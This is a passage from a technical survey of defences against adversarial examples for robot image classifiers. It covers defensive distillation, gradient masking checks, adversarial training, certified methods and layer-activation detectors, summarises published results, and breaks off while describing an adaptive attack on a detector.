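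### The fast gradient sign method

Carlini and Wagner write that the fast gradient sign method still fails on distilled networks after the attacker divides the logits, and that they can't explain why. They cite the 2016 note by Papernot and McDaniel, which reports a low success rate for the fast gradient sign method but doesn't mention dividing the logits. The note appeared in the same month as Carlini and Wagner's first attack and is the earliest further evidence for defensive distillation from its defenders.

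A re-test showed that this success rate means little. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, distilled networks at T = 50 and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST and on notMNIST, a similar collection of letters, most of the resulting images were identical to the originals, and they didn't fool undefended networks either. Against adversarial examples made for other networks, the distilled networks generally did no better than undefended ones and often did worse.

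The targeted version of the same one-step attack does work. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, explain this with the rates given above. An untargeted attack raises the loss for "cup", and all the rates are zero because the network is already certain of "cup". A targeted attack lowers the loss for another class, such as "detergent". The probability of "detergent" is 0 and the attacker wants it to be 1, so the rate for its logit is 0 − 1 = −1. The rate for "cup" is 1 − 0 = 1. Neither is small, so the attacker doesn't have to divide the logits. Katzir and Elovici showed this on a two-digit version of MNIST at T = 30, and Ross and Doshi-Velez found the same on their datasets.

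Software details may explain some of the disagreement. A program that computes the loss directly from the logits obtains the rate of −1, but one that first computes the probability of "detergent", rounds it to zero and then takes the logarithm gets no usable gradient. This difference doesn't explain the failure with divided logits, though.

Among untargeted attacks, defensive distillation is highly effective only against those that try to raise the loss of the correct label. Katzir and Elovici claim that it is highly effective against untargeted attacks generally, but an attacker who will accept any wrong label can run a targeted attack towards each wrong label and keep the result closest to the original image. Carlini and Wagner did this to the distilled CIFAR-10 network and succeeded every time, with an average L2 change of 0.36.

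Katzir and Elovici also argue that blocking targeted attacks would stop the network from learning, since training and attack use the same gradient. But their proof covers only the gradient at the logits. An attacker also needs the logits to respond strongly to small changes in the pixels, and training can reduce that response without stopping the network from learning.

In their most useful experiment, they trained a single network on hard labels at a high temperature, without a teacher, and lowered the temperature to 1 for use. The 2015 study lacked this comparison. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network matched full defensive distillation in both accuracy and resistance to attack. Training a second network on the first one's outputs therefore appears to add nothing.

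### Extended defensive distillation

In 2017, Papernot and McDaniel acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that attackers can evade the original method with transfer attacks and optimisation attacks. They attributed the second weakness to gradient masking. Their new version keeps the teacher and student but replaces the high temperature with T = 1 throughout.

It also adds an "outlier" class for images that the network should not trust. To decide how much of each label to give this class, they run the teacher on every training image 20 times, each time switching off a random selection of its units. If the logits vary a lot between runs, the teacher is uncertain about the image. The new label for an image is

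outlier = α · (uncertainty of the image / highest uncertainty in the training set)

correct class = 1 − outlier

and every other class gets zero. With α = 0.9, the value they used, an image with half the highest uncertainty gets 0.45 for "outlier" and 0.55 for its correct class. The most uncertain image of all gets 0.9 and 0.1, so the student learns to treat it as an outlier. A further term in the training loss, based on the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one, is meant to deal with very small perturbations.

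The student can no longer learn from these labels which classes look alike. The new method also drops the high temperature, so it has little in common with the old one except that one network labels the training data for another.

The network correctly labelled 97.28% of clean MNIST digits, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and put fewer than 1% in the outlier class. It either flagged or correctly labelled a large share of the fast gradient and JSMA examples with an L2 norm below 4. Adversarial examples made for other networks fooled it about as often as direct attacks did, which is some evidence against gradient masking.

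The defence was weaker against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Papernot and McDaniel report that the attack could evade it at κ between 2 and 2.5. This narrow range is enough because the attacker chooses κ. Papernot and McDaniel call their evaluation preliminary, and it covers only MNIST.

### Checks for gradient masking

Defensive distillation was an early case of a common problem. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. The researchers broke six of them completely and one partially, within the budgets that the defenders themselves had set. They found three causes, each with its own remedy:

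- Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. The attacker runs this step normally but uses a smooth substitute for it when computing the gradient.
- Some add randomness, so that a single gradient is misleading. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some run such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the search in terms of other variables that avoid the chain.

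Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients. They didn't check defensive distillation for these signs, but the experiments above show what most of the checks would have found.

| Check | Warning sign | Result for a distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a one-step attack with an iterative one | The one-step attack does better | Probably no warning, as a zero gradient stops both |
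| Compare gradient attacks with attacks that need no access to the weights | The attacks without access do better | Warning: on MNIST, JSMA succeeded in 0.45% of attempts, and up to 100% of transferred examples worked |
| Remove the limit on the perturbation | The attack still fails on some images | Warning: the older attacks failed even without a limit |
| Try many random perturbations | They find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Probably no warning, as random noise rarely changes a label |
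| Raise the perturbation budget | The success rate hardly rises | Warning: a zero gradient leaves the image unchanged at any budget |

Three of the five checks would probably have exposed the defence's weakness in 2015. An even simpler check is to count the images whose gradient is practically zero, a number the defenders already had.

The 2018 study also compared direct and transferred attacks on thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, the defence appeared to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a direct attack. Examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, which should not happen if the direct attack is working properly. With a better attack, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than for adversarial training alone.

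Athalye and colleagues say that the checks may not cover every case, so a defence that passes all five may still be masking its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the checks as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise to the network. Failing a check is good evidence against a defence, but one that passes them all should still be tested with adaptive attacks.

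### Adversarial training

Adversarial training was one of the two approaches in the 2018 study that did not rely on masked gradients. It looks for the weights that make the following quantity as small as possible:

average over the training images of [ highest loss within the perturbation budget ]

In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images to approximate the highest loss, then adjusts the weights to lower it. Athalye and colleagues attacked a network trained this way on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and it kept 47% accuracy. The network was far from secure, but the attacks revealed no hidden weakness. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, still call adversarial training the most effective defence among those that rely on experiments instead of proofs.

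Adversarial training has drawbacks beyond longer training and lower accuracy on clean images. Athalye and colleagues note that it is difficult to carry out on ImageNet, and that training only on L-infinity perturbations gives limited protection under other norms. A robot trained to withstand slight changes across the whole image may therefore still be vulnerable to a sticker. The network can also overfit. Its accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while its accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. The trainer therefore has to track accuracy on attacked images kept out of training and save the network when that accuracy peaks.

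### Certified methods

Attacks only put an upper limit on a classifier's robustness. A certified method gives a lower limit by proving that no perturbation up to a given size can change the label of a given image.

The proof is easy for a linear classifier. In the three-pixel example, the score for "cup" minus the score for "detergent" was 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃. If each pixel changes by at most ε, this difference changes by at most (2 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 3.5ε. So if the score for "detergent" is 0.525 higher than the score for "cup", no attack can change the label unless it changes at least one pixel by more than 0.525/3.5 = 0.15.

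In a deep network, a verifier can work out the range of values that each activation could take and pass these ranges from layer to layer. This usually overestimates what an attacker can do, because it allows every activation to take its worst value at once, even if no single image could cause that. The proof may therefore fail on many images on which the classifier is robust. Training the network to keep these ranges narrow helps, but usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Randomised smoothing instead classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. A large majority guarantees, with a stated high probability, that no perturbation below a certain L2 norm can change the result. Smoothing needs many runs of the network per image, and a small onboard computer may be too slow for this.

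A certificate also holds only for the norm and budget in the proof, so a proof for small changes to every pixel does not cover printed patches and stickers. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes these as among the most common physical attacks on vision systems.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarial distillation is a later form of distillation in which the teacher is a network that already resists attacks, often a large one. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on adversarial images. This method aims to make a small network more robust than adversarial training alone could, which is attractive for a robot with limited memory.

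In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, Ullah, Zaidi and Munir (2025) train four teachers, each on a different attack. The student then learns from all four using only clean images. On MNIST, the student's accuracy under PGD was 93.0% with a perturbation budget of 0.1, 90.1% with 0.2 and 89.3% with 0.3.

Tripling the budget lowered the student's accuracy by less than four percentage points, which is the last warning sign in the table. This doesn't prove that the student is masking its gradients, but masking could have weakened all four attacks in the test, because they were closely related gradient methods. A useful further test would be a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every pixel of any digit the same mid-grey. All the images would then be identical, and the classifier could be right about only one class in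 ten. High accuracy under PGD at that budget would therefore mean that PGD was missing adversarial images that exist. The Carlini-Wagner attack, transferred examples and AutoAttack would also be useful tests.

Even when the student trains on adversarial images, a more robust teacher often produces a less robust student. Lee and Chung trace this to training images that a small network can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 networks of each size on CIFAR-10, using six methods and ten random starting points, and looked for images that all 60 got wrong under attack. There were 8,979 such images for a small network, MobileNet-V2, and 1,559 for the largest network. Most of the small network's failures therefore occur because it lacks the capacity to use the features that would identify the images, not because the images are faulty.

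A strong teacher can use those features and is confident about the images. The student has to match this confidence but can't use the features, so it memorises accidental details of each image, and an attacker can exploit its reliance on them. If the teacher is also unsure about these images, the student doesn't need to memorise such details. Lee and Chung prove that this happens in a simplified two-layer network that can't represent one of the features.

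They then compared two robust teachers on CIFAR-10, using five distillation methods with each. They measured each teacher's uncertainty on the difficult images by the entropy of its predictions, which is 0 if one class gets all the probability and about 2.3 if all ten classes are equally likely.

| Teacher | Entropy on difficult images | Student accuracy, clean images | Student accuracy, AutoAttack | Fall from best accuracy under PGD |
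|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.059 | 84.3% | 40.7% | 7.2 points |
| Unsure | 1.882 | 85.1% | 50.6% | 0.5 points |

The student figures are averages over the five methods. The choice of teacher changed the students' results under AutoAttack by about ten points, more than the choice of method did. Two teachers could also differ in other ways, but a comparison of many public models showed the same pattern. Students of the more robust teachers tended to do worse.

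Someone choosing a teacher for a robot's classifier can compare candidates before training the student, using a method that Lee and Chung suggest. The method is to adversarially train one ordinary network, collect the training images that it still gets wrong under attack at its best point in training, and measure each candidate teacher's entropy on those images. The best candidate is a robust teacher that is unsure about them, as shown by high entropy.

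## Building a detector on a layer's activations

A layer-activation detector is a second model that takes the outputs of one or more of the classifier's layers as input and predicts whether someone has manipulated the image. It doesn't change the classifier, unlike distillation and adversarial training, which make the classifier's label harder to flip. If the detector flags an image, the robot can stop or ask a person before it acts on the label. The iCub's rejection rule is similar, but it reuses the scores of the SVMs that choose the label.

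An evasion attack makes a small change to an image's pixels that leads to a large change in the classifier's output, so the difference must grow as it passes through the network. A detector looks for signs of this growth in a layer's activations.

All the results below except GraphRectify's concern attackers who know the classifier but ignore the detector, so they don't show how well a detector would work against someone who tries to fool both models at once.

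### A small network trained on adversarial twins

The most direct approach is to show a second network many manipulated images and let it learn the difference. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, did this in four steps:

1. Train the classifier on ordinary images and freeze its weights.
2. Attack the classifier on every training image, which gives each image an adversarial twin.
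3. Run the originals and the twins through the classifier and read the activations at one chosen layer.
4. Train a small network on these activations to output 0 for an original and 1 for a twin.

The small network's output p estimates the probability that the image is adversarial. The loss is −log(1 − p) for an original and −log p for its adversarial twin. If p is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 for a twin but 2.3 for an original, so training pushes p down for originals and up for twins. The classifier's weights stay fixed during training, so adding the detector doesn't change its labels.

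Metzen and colleagues tested this on a 32-layer CIFAR-10 network that labelled 91.3% of clean test images correctly. They trained the detector on 45,000 training images and an adversarial copy of each, then tested it on the test images and their adversarial copies, so guessing would score 50%. The detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time for those that cut it below 10%. People could not see the perturbations, the smallest of which changed each pixel value by at most one brightness level out of 255.

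These figures combine two kinds of error. A detector that is right 90% of the time might miss 10% of the twins and flag 10% of the originals, or catch every twin and flag 20% of the originals. The second detector would be a nuisance in a household robot, because nearly all the images its camera takes are clean.

To explain why such faint changes can be detected, Metzen and colleagues refer to Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary. If the boundary runs close to the data, an attack pushes images away from the data and towards the boundary, and a detector can learn to recognise this direction. This works only if the attack pushes different images in similar directions, and Metzen and colleagues' results suggest that the attacks they tested do. The detector may therefore learn the directions typical of one attack algorithm, which would help little against another.

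### Attacks missing from the training data

Metzen and colleagues trained detectors on one attack and tested them on others. The table shows the detectors' accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. "Iterative" refers to the attack that repeats the gradient step, which has one version for each norm.

| Trained on | Fast gradient sign | Iterative, L-infinity | Iterative, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L-infinity |
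|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| Iterative, L-infinity | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| Iterative, L2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool, L2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

A detector trained on the fast gradient sign method was right 89% of the time on that attack but 61% of the time on one version of DeepFool. Detectors trained on DeepFool did well on every attack tested. The test set had only 500 original images, so differences of one or two points mean little, but the larger gaps are clear.

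On CIFAR-10, by contrast, detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on the other attacks, while those trained on iterative attacks did fairly well on DeepFool. A defender therefore can't assume that one attack is the best to train on for every classifier, and has to measure a table like this for the robot's own network.

Detectors trained on small perturbations generally recognised larger ones from the same attack, but those trained on large perturbations often missed small ones. It therefore seems sensible to train on the smallest perturbations that still fool the classifier.

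On the ImageNet subset, the detectors were right at least 85% of the time when tested on the attack they were trained on, except for the iterative L2 attack at its smallest budget, where the detector never got above chance (50%). That budget was an L2 norm of 400, or about one brightness level per value if spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image. But a detector trained on the same attack at three times the budget recognised the small perturbations 78% of the time, so they were detectable and the first detector had failed to learn how. A detector stuck at chance may only need another starting point, another layer or easier examples at the start of training.

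### Which layer to read

In an early layer, the perturbation has had little chance to grow. Later layers show its effect on the label but lose much of the image's spatial detail. Metzen and colleagues found that a middle layer, which held fairly abstract features at full spatial resolution, worked best for detecting the gradient-sign attacks and their L2 variant. A later layer worked best for detecting DeepFool, possibly because DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes and so leaves weaker traces in earlier layers.

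In *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020), Sivamani, Sahay and El Gamal attached four detectors to an 18-layer network, one after each of its four main blocks. The table shows the share of manipulated CIFAR-10 images that each detector flagged. The last row is for a system that raises an alarm if at least two of the four detectors flag an image.

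| Detector | Fast gradient sign | PGD | Carlini-Wagner, L2 | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 89.0% | 69.5% | 65.5% | 72.1% |
| After block 2 | 94.4% | 78.9% | 73.0% | 84.5% |
| After block 3 | 94.0% | 82.0% | 77.0% | 84.5% |
| After block 4 | 95.5% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 87.9% |
| Two or more agree | 97.5% | 85.4% | 85.0% | 94.2% |

Here the last detector did best against every attack, as it did on MNIST. In a third study, *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016), the best layer differed between networks. In AlexNet, detection accuracy rose from 57.5% at the earliest layer listed to 79.0% at the last. In VGG-16, a deeper ImageNet network, it peaked at 84.1% near the start and was about ten points lower in most of the later layers. The best layer seems to depend on both the classifier and the attack. Since the detectors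 are small, a defender can train one at each of several layers and compare them on images kept out of training.

### Combining several layers

With several detectors, someone has to decide how many must agree before the robot raises an alarm. Suppose there are four, each flags 90% of manipulated images and 5% of clean ones, and their errors are independent:

| Rule for an alarm | Manipulated images flagged | Clean images flagged |
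|---|---|---|
| Any one detector | 99.99% | 18.5% |
| At least two | 99.6% | 1.4% |
| All four | 65.6% | 0.0006% |

In practice, detectors on the same network are not independent. If Sivamani and colleagues' four detectors had been independent, the rule of two would have caught about 94% of the Carlini-Wagner images instead of 85%. The detectors evidently tend to miss the same images, so adding more of them helps less than the calculation predicts.

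The observer networks raised false alarms on at most 12 in 10,000 clean images. But Sivamani and colleagues trained a separate set of detectors for each attack and tested each set only on that attack, while a robot's owner doesn't know which attack will come. The perturbations may also have been easy to spot. The budget for the gradient-sign attacks was 0.2, which is over six times the usual budget for CIFAR-10 if it refers to pixel values between 0 and 1.

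Li and Li chose the opposite rule, a cascade. The first stage reads the first layer, and if it judges the image clean, the image passes at once. Only suspicious images go on to the next stage, so an alarm requires every stage to agree. If stage i flags a share tᵢ of the manipulated images that reach it and a share fᵢ of the clean ones, the whole cascade flags

t₁ × t₂ × … of the manipulated images and f₁ × f₂ × … of the clean ones.

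Each stage must therefore clear almost no manipulated images. For AlexNet, Li and Li set every stage to flag 97% of the manipulated images it receives, so about 86% (0.97⁵) are flagged by all five stages. Each stage can raise many false alarms, because an image must be flagged by every stage to be rejected. If each stage wrongly flagged half the clean images it received, only about 3% would be flagged by all five. The design also saves time, because most clean images leave early. In VGG-16, the first stage could clear more than 80% of them without clearing any manipulated images.

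The cascade was right 83.4% of the time on AlexNet and 90.7% on VGG-16, with adversarial examples from the search method of Szegedy and colleagues. It was also 97.3% accurate on a kind of image missing from its training data, but those images came from an evolutionary algorithm and looked nothing like photographs, so they were an easy test. When Carlini and Wagner trained the first stage on their own attack on MNIST, it caught only 62% of the adversarial examples and flagged 37% of the clean images.

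### Measuring how unusual the activations are

A defender can describe what clean activations look like and flag whatever falls outside that description, instead of training a network to spot manipulation. Li and Li began by describing clean activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which orders the directions in a layer's activations from the one along which images vary most to the one along which they vary least. Adversarial examples looked just like ordinary images along the first two directions, but some were five or ten standard deviations from the average along the last thousand or more.

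This fits the idea of a boundary tilted along a direction in which the data hardly vary. A detector that used only these last directions was right more than 99% of the time, but Li and Li dropped it. These directions contribute almost nothing to the label, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the traces of the attack from them, and the image would still get the wrong label.

Their cascade uses other statistics, computed over all positions in an image. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so a single image provides many samples of each filter's output. For each PCA direction, the detector averages the absolute value of the output along that direction, in units of its standard deviation on clean images. It also computes the minimum, maximum and quartiles of each filter's output. At each stage, an SVM learns to distinguish clean images from adversarial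 ones using these statistics.

**Mahalanobis distance.** This measure also counts a deviation for more if clean images rarely vary in that direction. Lee and colleagues introduced it for this purpose in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). With a(x) as the layer's activations, μ_c as their average over the training images of class c, and Σ as the table of their variances and covariances, the score is

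M(x) = the largest value, over all classes c, of −(a(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ_c)

Suppose a layer has two unrelated activations with variances of 4 and 0.01. An image whose first activation differs from the average cup's by 2 has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. An image whose second activation differs by only 0.5 has a squared distance of 0.5²/0.01 = 25, so it is much more suspicious even though its Euclidean distance is smaller.

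The method shifts the image slightly towards the nearest class before taking the final measurement. It repeats the calculation at every layer and takes a weighted sum of the scores. According to *Igeood* (2022), a logistic regression learns these weights from a mixture of normal and abnormal examples. The method therefore needs some adversarial images, though far less of it depends on them than in a trained network.

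A later study, *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), replaced the separate class averages with a single average for all images. This version detected adversarial examples about as well. It also worked well on DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and iterative attacks after training only on the fast gradient sign method. The detector may therefore work because adversarial images are unlike any clean image, rather than because they are unlike the class in their label.

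**Kernel density.** The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a single cloud around its average. Classes can have more complicated shapes, so Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, compared an image with all n training images of the class the network had chosen:

density = (1/n) · Σ e^(−‖a(x) − a(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here a(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, and σ sets how close two images must be to count as neighbours. For example, the layer might have a single activation, with σ = 1 and three training images of cups at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. A new image with an activation of 1.1 gets a density of 0.96, and one with an activation of 3 gets 0.02. If the classifier labels both "cup", the second image is suspicious.

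The method misses an adversarial example that lies close to real cups. Feinman and colleagues saw how this could happen when they followed an iterative attack on a few MNIST digits. With each step, the density fell for the correct class and rose for the wrong one, so by this measure a longer attack produced an image more like an ordinary one of the wrong class. They therefore added a second measure, based on how much the output varies over 50 runs with random units switched off.

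Together, the two measures reached an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. Feinman and colleagues also put images with random noise among the clean ones, so the detector could not succeed by flagging anything noisy. A test for a robot should also count noisy images as clean, since the robot's camera produces noise in poor light.

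**Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).** Ma and colleagues proposed this measure in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018). It depends on how quickly an image gains neighbours as the search moves outwards. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius gives four times as many neighbours, and in a solid block it gives eight times as many. From the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours, the usual estimate of the dimension is

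LID = −1 / (average of log(rᵢ / r_k))

Adversarial examples tend to have a higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than clean images. Three neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 give a LID of about 3.3. Distances of 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give a LID of about 19, because the neighbours are all nearly the same distance away, as they are in a space with many dimensions. The detector computes the LID at every layer and trains a classifier on the results.

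Local intrinsic dimensionality distinguished clean images from adversarial ones made with several attacks, including fast gradient sign and Carlini-Wagner. But Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, found that it fails on examples transferred from another network. An attacker who has no access to the weights of the robot's classifier and must rely on transfer could therefore evade this detector without knowing about it.

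**Activation codes.** Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, in *SafetyNet*, threw most of the information in the activations away. Their detector compares each activation in a late layer with a threshold and keeps only a 1 or a 0. With a threshold of 0.5, activations of 0.1, 0.7 and 2.3 become the code 0, 1, 1. An RBF SVM then compares the code c with stored codes cᵢ from clean and adversarial images:

score = Σ αᵢ yᵢ e^(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b

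The label yᵢ indicates whether the stored code came from a natural or an attacked image, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the offset b. The idea is that an attack activates combinations of units that natural images rarely activate.

SafetyNet detected an attack it had trained on about as well as the network of Metzen and colleagues did, and it lost less accuracy on new attacks. Its inventors think this is because the coarse codes keep the SVM from fitting subtle details of one attack.

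Detectors were also tested on two layers of a system that checks whether a photograph and its depth map show a real scene. A pair was flagged if either detector responded. This caught 83% to 90% of the manipulated pairs, depending on whether the scene was real, but also falsely flagged 13% to 19% of the pairs that nobody had attacked.

The system flagged 82% of pairs that had only gone through heavy JPEG compression. This is useful for checking photographs, because compression is a form of tampering, but it would cause constant false alarms in a robot that compresses its camera images to send them to another computer.

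### Inconsistency between layers

The detectors described so far mostly test whether the activations at a layer are unusual. Another group compares activations across layers. If a bottle of detergent has been altered so that the classifier labels it a cup, its activations should still resemble those of detergent in the early layers, but those of a cup in the last layers.

Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, gave every layer its own label for the image, taken from the five training images with the most similar activations. They then measured how often the label of a clean image changes from one layer to the next. These changes are common early on and rare near the end. The score for an image adds one term for each step between layers:

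log Pᵢ if the label changes at step i, and log(1 − Pᵢ) if it stays the same

where Pᵢ is the probability of a change for clean images. Suppose there are three steps with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.01. An image whose label changes only at the first step scores about −1.0. One whose label changes only at the last step scores about −5.2 and looks much more suspicious.

Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the detector reached an AUC of 91% on MNIST and 92% on CIFAR-10. For a robot, 92% is the relevant CIFAR-10 figure. Katzir and Elovici emphasise 95%, which leaves out clean images that the classifier mislabels, and a robot can't leave those out. These mislabelled images made up 6.3% of all images but 30–40% of the false alarms, so many of these alarms would have stopped the robot from acting on a wrong label.

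A simpler version from 2025 needs no search for neighbours. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, stored the average activations of each class at each layer. For a new image they compute the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated, and add the similarities up over the layers:

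S_c = Σ ω_l · cos(a_l(x), μ_c,l)

Here ω_l is the weight of layer l. The activations of a clean cup image stay close to the cup average at every layer, so the image gets a high total for that class. The activations of a manipulated image are close to one class in the early layers and another in the later layers, so its total is lower for every class. The system flags an image if its highest total is below a threshold.

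This method caught 80.3% of the adversarial examples for one CIFAR-10 network and was 82.8% accurate for another. Sun and colleagues say it needs no prior information about attacks, but they set the threshold using both clean and adversarial images. They don't report a separate false-alarm rate.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, first measured where a perturbation grows. They compared clean images with altered copies at every layer and computed how much the difference increased from each layer to the next. They used harmless changes, such as cropping, flipping and noise, as a reference. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, an average of 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the reference at some layer, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. For attacked images, the largest increase between layers made up 70% of the total growth on average.

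A robot has no clean copy to compare with, so the detector needs a substitute. Yun and colleagues train small networks on clean images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last one. If an attack has changed the last layer without a matching change earlier, the reconstruction should be poor. With n reconstructed layers, the score is

(log n − H) · log(average error)

where H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax. The first factor is zero if the errors are equal and grows as they concentrate in one layer. Errors of 2, 2 and 2 give a score of 0, while errors of 1, 1 and 4, with the same average, give about 0.5.

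A second score, for the final layer, measures how much the probabilities change relative to the inner activations when the detector applies slight transformations to the image. The detector converts both scores to a common scale, using their distributions on clean images, and adds their squares.

The table compares its AUC on ImageNet with the figures that Yun and colleagues report for LID.

| Attack | LID, attack missing from training | LID, attack included in training | Layer inconsistency, trained on clean images only |
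|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 90.3% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| PGD | 52.6% | 98.1% | 99.99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | – | 58.8% | 91.2% |

In the PGD row, LID scores nearly perfectly if PGD was in its training data and close to chance if it was not. A test on familiar attacks can therefore greatly overstate how well a detector handles new ones. A detector trained only on clean images avoids this problem, though its designers still choose its formula with known attacks in mind.

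The detector's extra networks have 2.59 million weights, about one and a half times as many as the small CIFAR-10 classifier they protected. Another detector, which relies on a separate pretrained network, uses almost 12 times as many weights as the classifier. This difference matters on a robot with little spare memory.

### Moving a detector to a new classifier

A layer-activation detector works only with the network it was built for. If the robot's owner installs a better classifier, the new layers may have a different number of activations, and even if the number is the same, each activation will represent something different.

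Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) reuse part of the old detector in *GraphRectify*. Their detector condenses the activations of four layers into four lists of 128 numbers and learns how these lists relate to each other in clean and manipulated images. For a new classifier, they keep this learned part and train only an adapter, which translates the new activations into the form the detector uses. The adapter also receives the old classifier's response to the same image and uses it to correct the translation slightly.

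They tested three changes of network on three datasets, using four attacks that tried to fool the classifier and the detector together. The averages over all conditions were:

| Detector for the new classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Old detector without training on the new network | 29.9% |
| New detector trained from scratch | 84.0% |
| Old detector with the adapter | 87.7% |

Without adaptation, the old detector did worse than guessing with the new classifier. It tended to give clean images higher suspicion scores than manipulated ones, so an owner who replaces the classifier should also update the detector.

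The gain over training from scratch is modest and depends on the amount of data. With only 1% of the training images, training from scratch did better, at 78.9% compared with 76.4%. This is a drawback for a robot that has only a few pictures of each household object. The adapted detector also has to run the old classifier as well as the new one on every image. With a fixed threshold, it was right only 70.8% of the time, which shows that a detector with a good AUC can still be unreliable in use.

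### Reading the evidence for a robot's detector

Few of these detectors were designed for robots. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) describes one that was. It is meant for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image instead of naming one object. Sharawy et al. report that the method distinguishes original from manipulated images, but their evidence doesn't establish this.

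The first problem is that the detector's design may not separate clean images from manipulated ones. Sharawy and colleagues freeze a pretrained network and train a new last layer with 102 classes. They then make a two-class detector by copying the first two rows of that layer's weights. Each row computes the logit of one class, so the detector can only compare how well those two classes fit an image. If the classes were "apple" and "bowl", it would sort images into apples and bowls. The method could work if they were "clean" and "manipulated", but Sharawy and colleagues don't say what the two classes are.

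The paper's clearest results concern the attack. As the fast gradient sign method's perturbation size rises from 0 to 0.1, the overlap between the predicted and correct regions falls from 1.00 to 0.10. This drop shows that the segmentation network is vulnerable, which is a reason to want a detector, but it is not evidence that this detector works. The perfect overlap without an attack suggests that the researchers compared the network's predictions with its own output on the clean image.

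The only results for the detector are validation figures from ten rounds of training on each of two networks. The accuracies are all 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0, the rounded values that a set of three images would give. In 16 of the 20 rounds, the average recall over the classes is 0.5, which a two-class model gets by labelling every image the same. The paper concludes that the larger network did better on every measure, but the smaller one reached an accuracy of 1.0 in three rounds and the larger one never exceeded 0.7.

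Sharawy and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's warning that adaptive attacks bypass many detectors, but they don't test their own detector against one. They also don't report a false-alarm rate. Someone deciding whether to install this detector couldn't tell from the paper how many attacks it would catch, or how often it would stop the robot when there was no attack.

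## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows of it

An attacker who knows that a robot has a detector needs an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector classifies as clean. An adaptive test checks whether such an image exists within the perturbation budget, which most of the tests in the previous section did not do.

An adaptive test must count the images that both fool the classifier and get past the detector. Suppose that out of 100 altered images, 60 fool the classifier and 60 get past the detector. The number that do both could be anywhere from 20 to 60.

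### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

Metzen and colleagues designed an adaptive attack on their own detector, the small network that reads one layer's activations. The attacker tries to make this sum as large as possible:

(1 − σ) · (classifier's loss for the correct label) + σ · (detector's loss for the answer "manipulated")

The first term grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label, and the second grows as the detector gives a higher probability that the image is clean. The weight σ ranges from 0, where the attack targets only the classifier, to 1, where it targets only the detector. At σ = 1 the attacker could succeed by leaving the image unchanged, so Metzen and colleagues counted only the altered images that the classifier mislabelled.

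The attack moves each pixel value in small steps, using only the signs of the two gradients:

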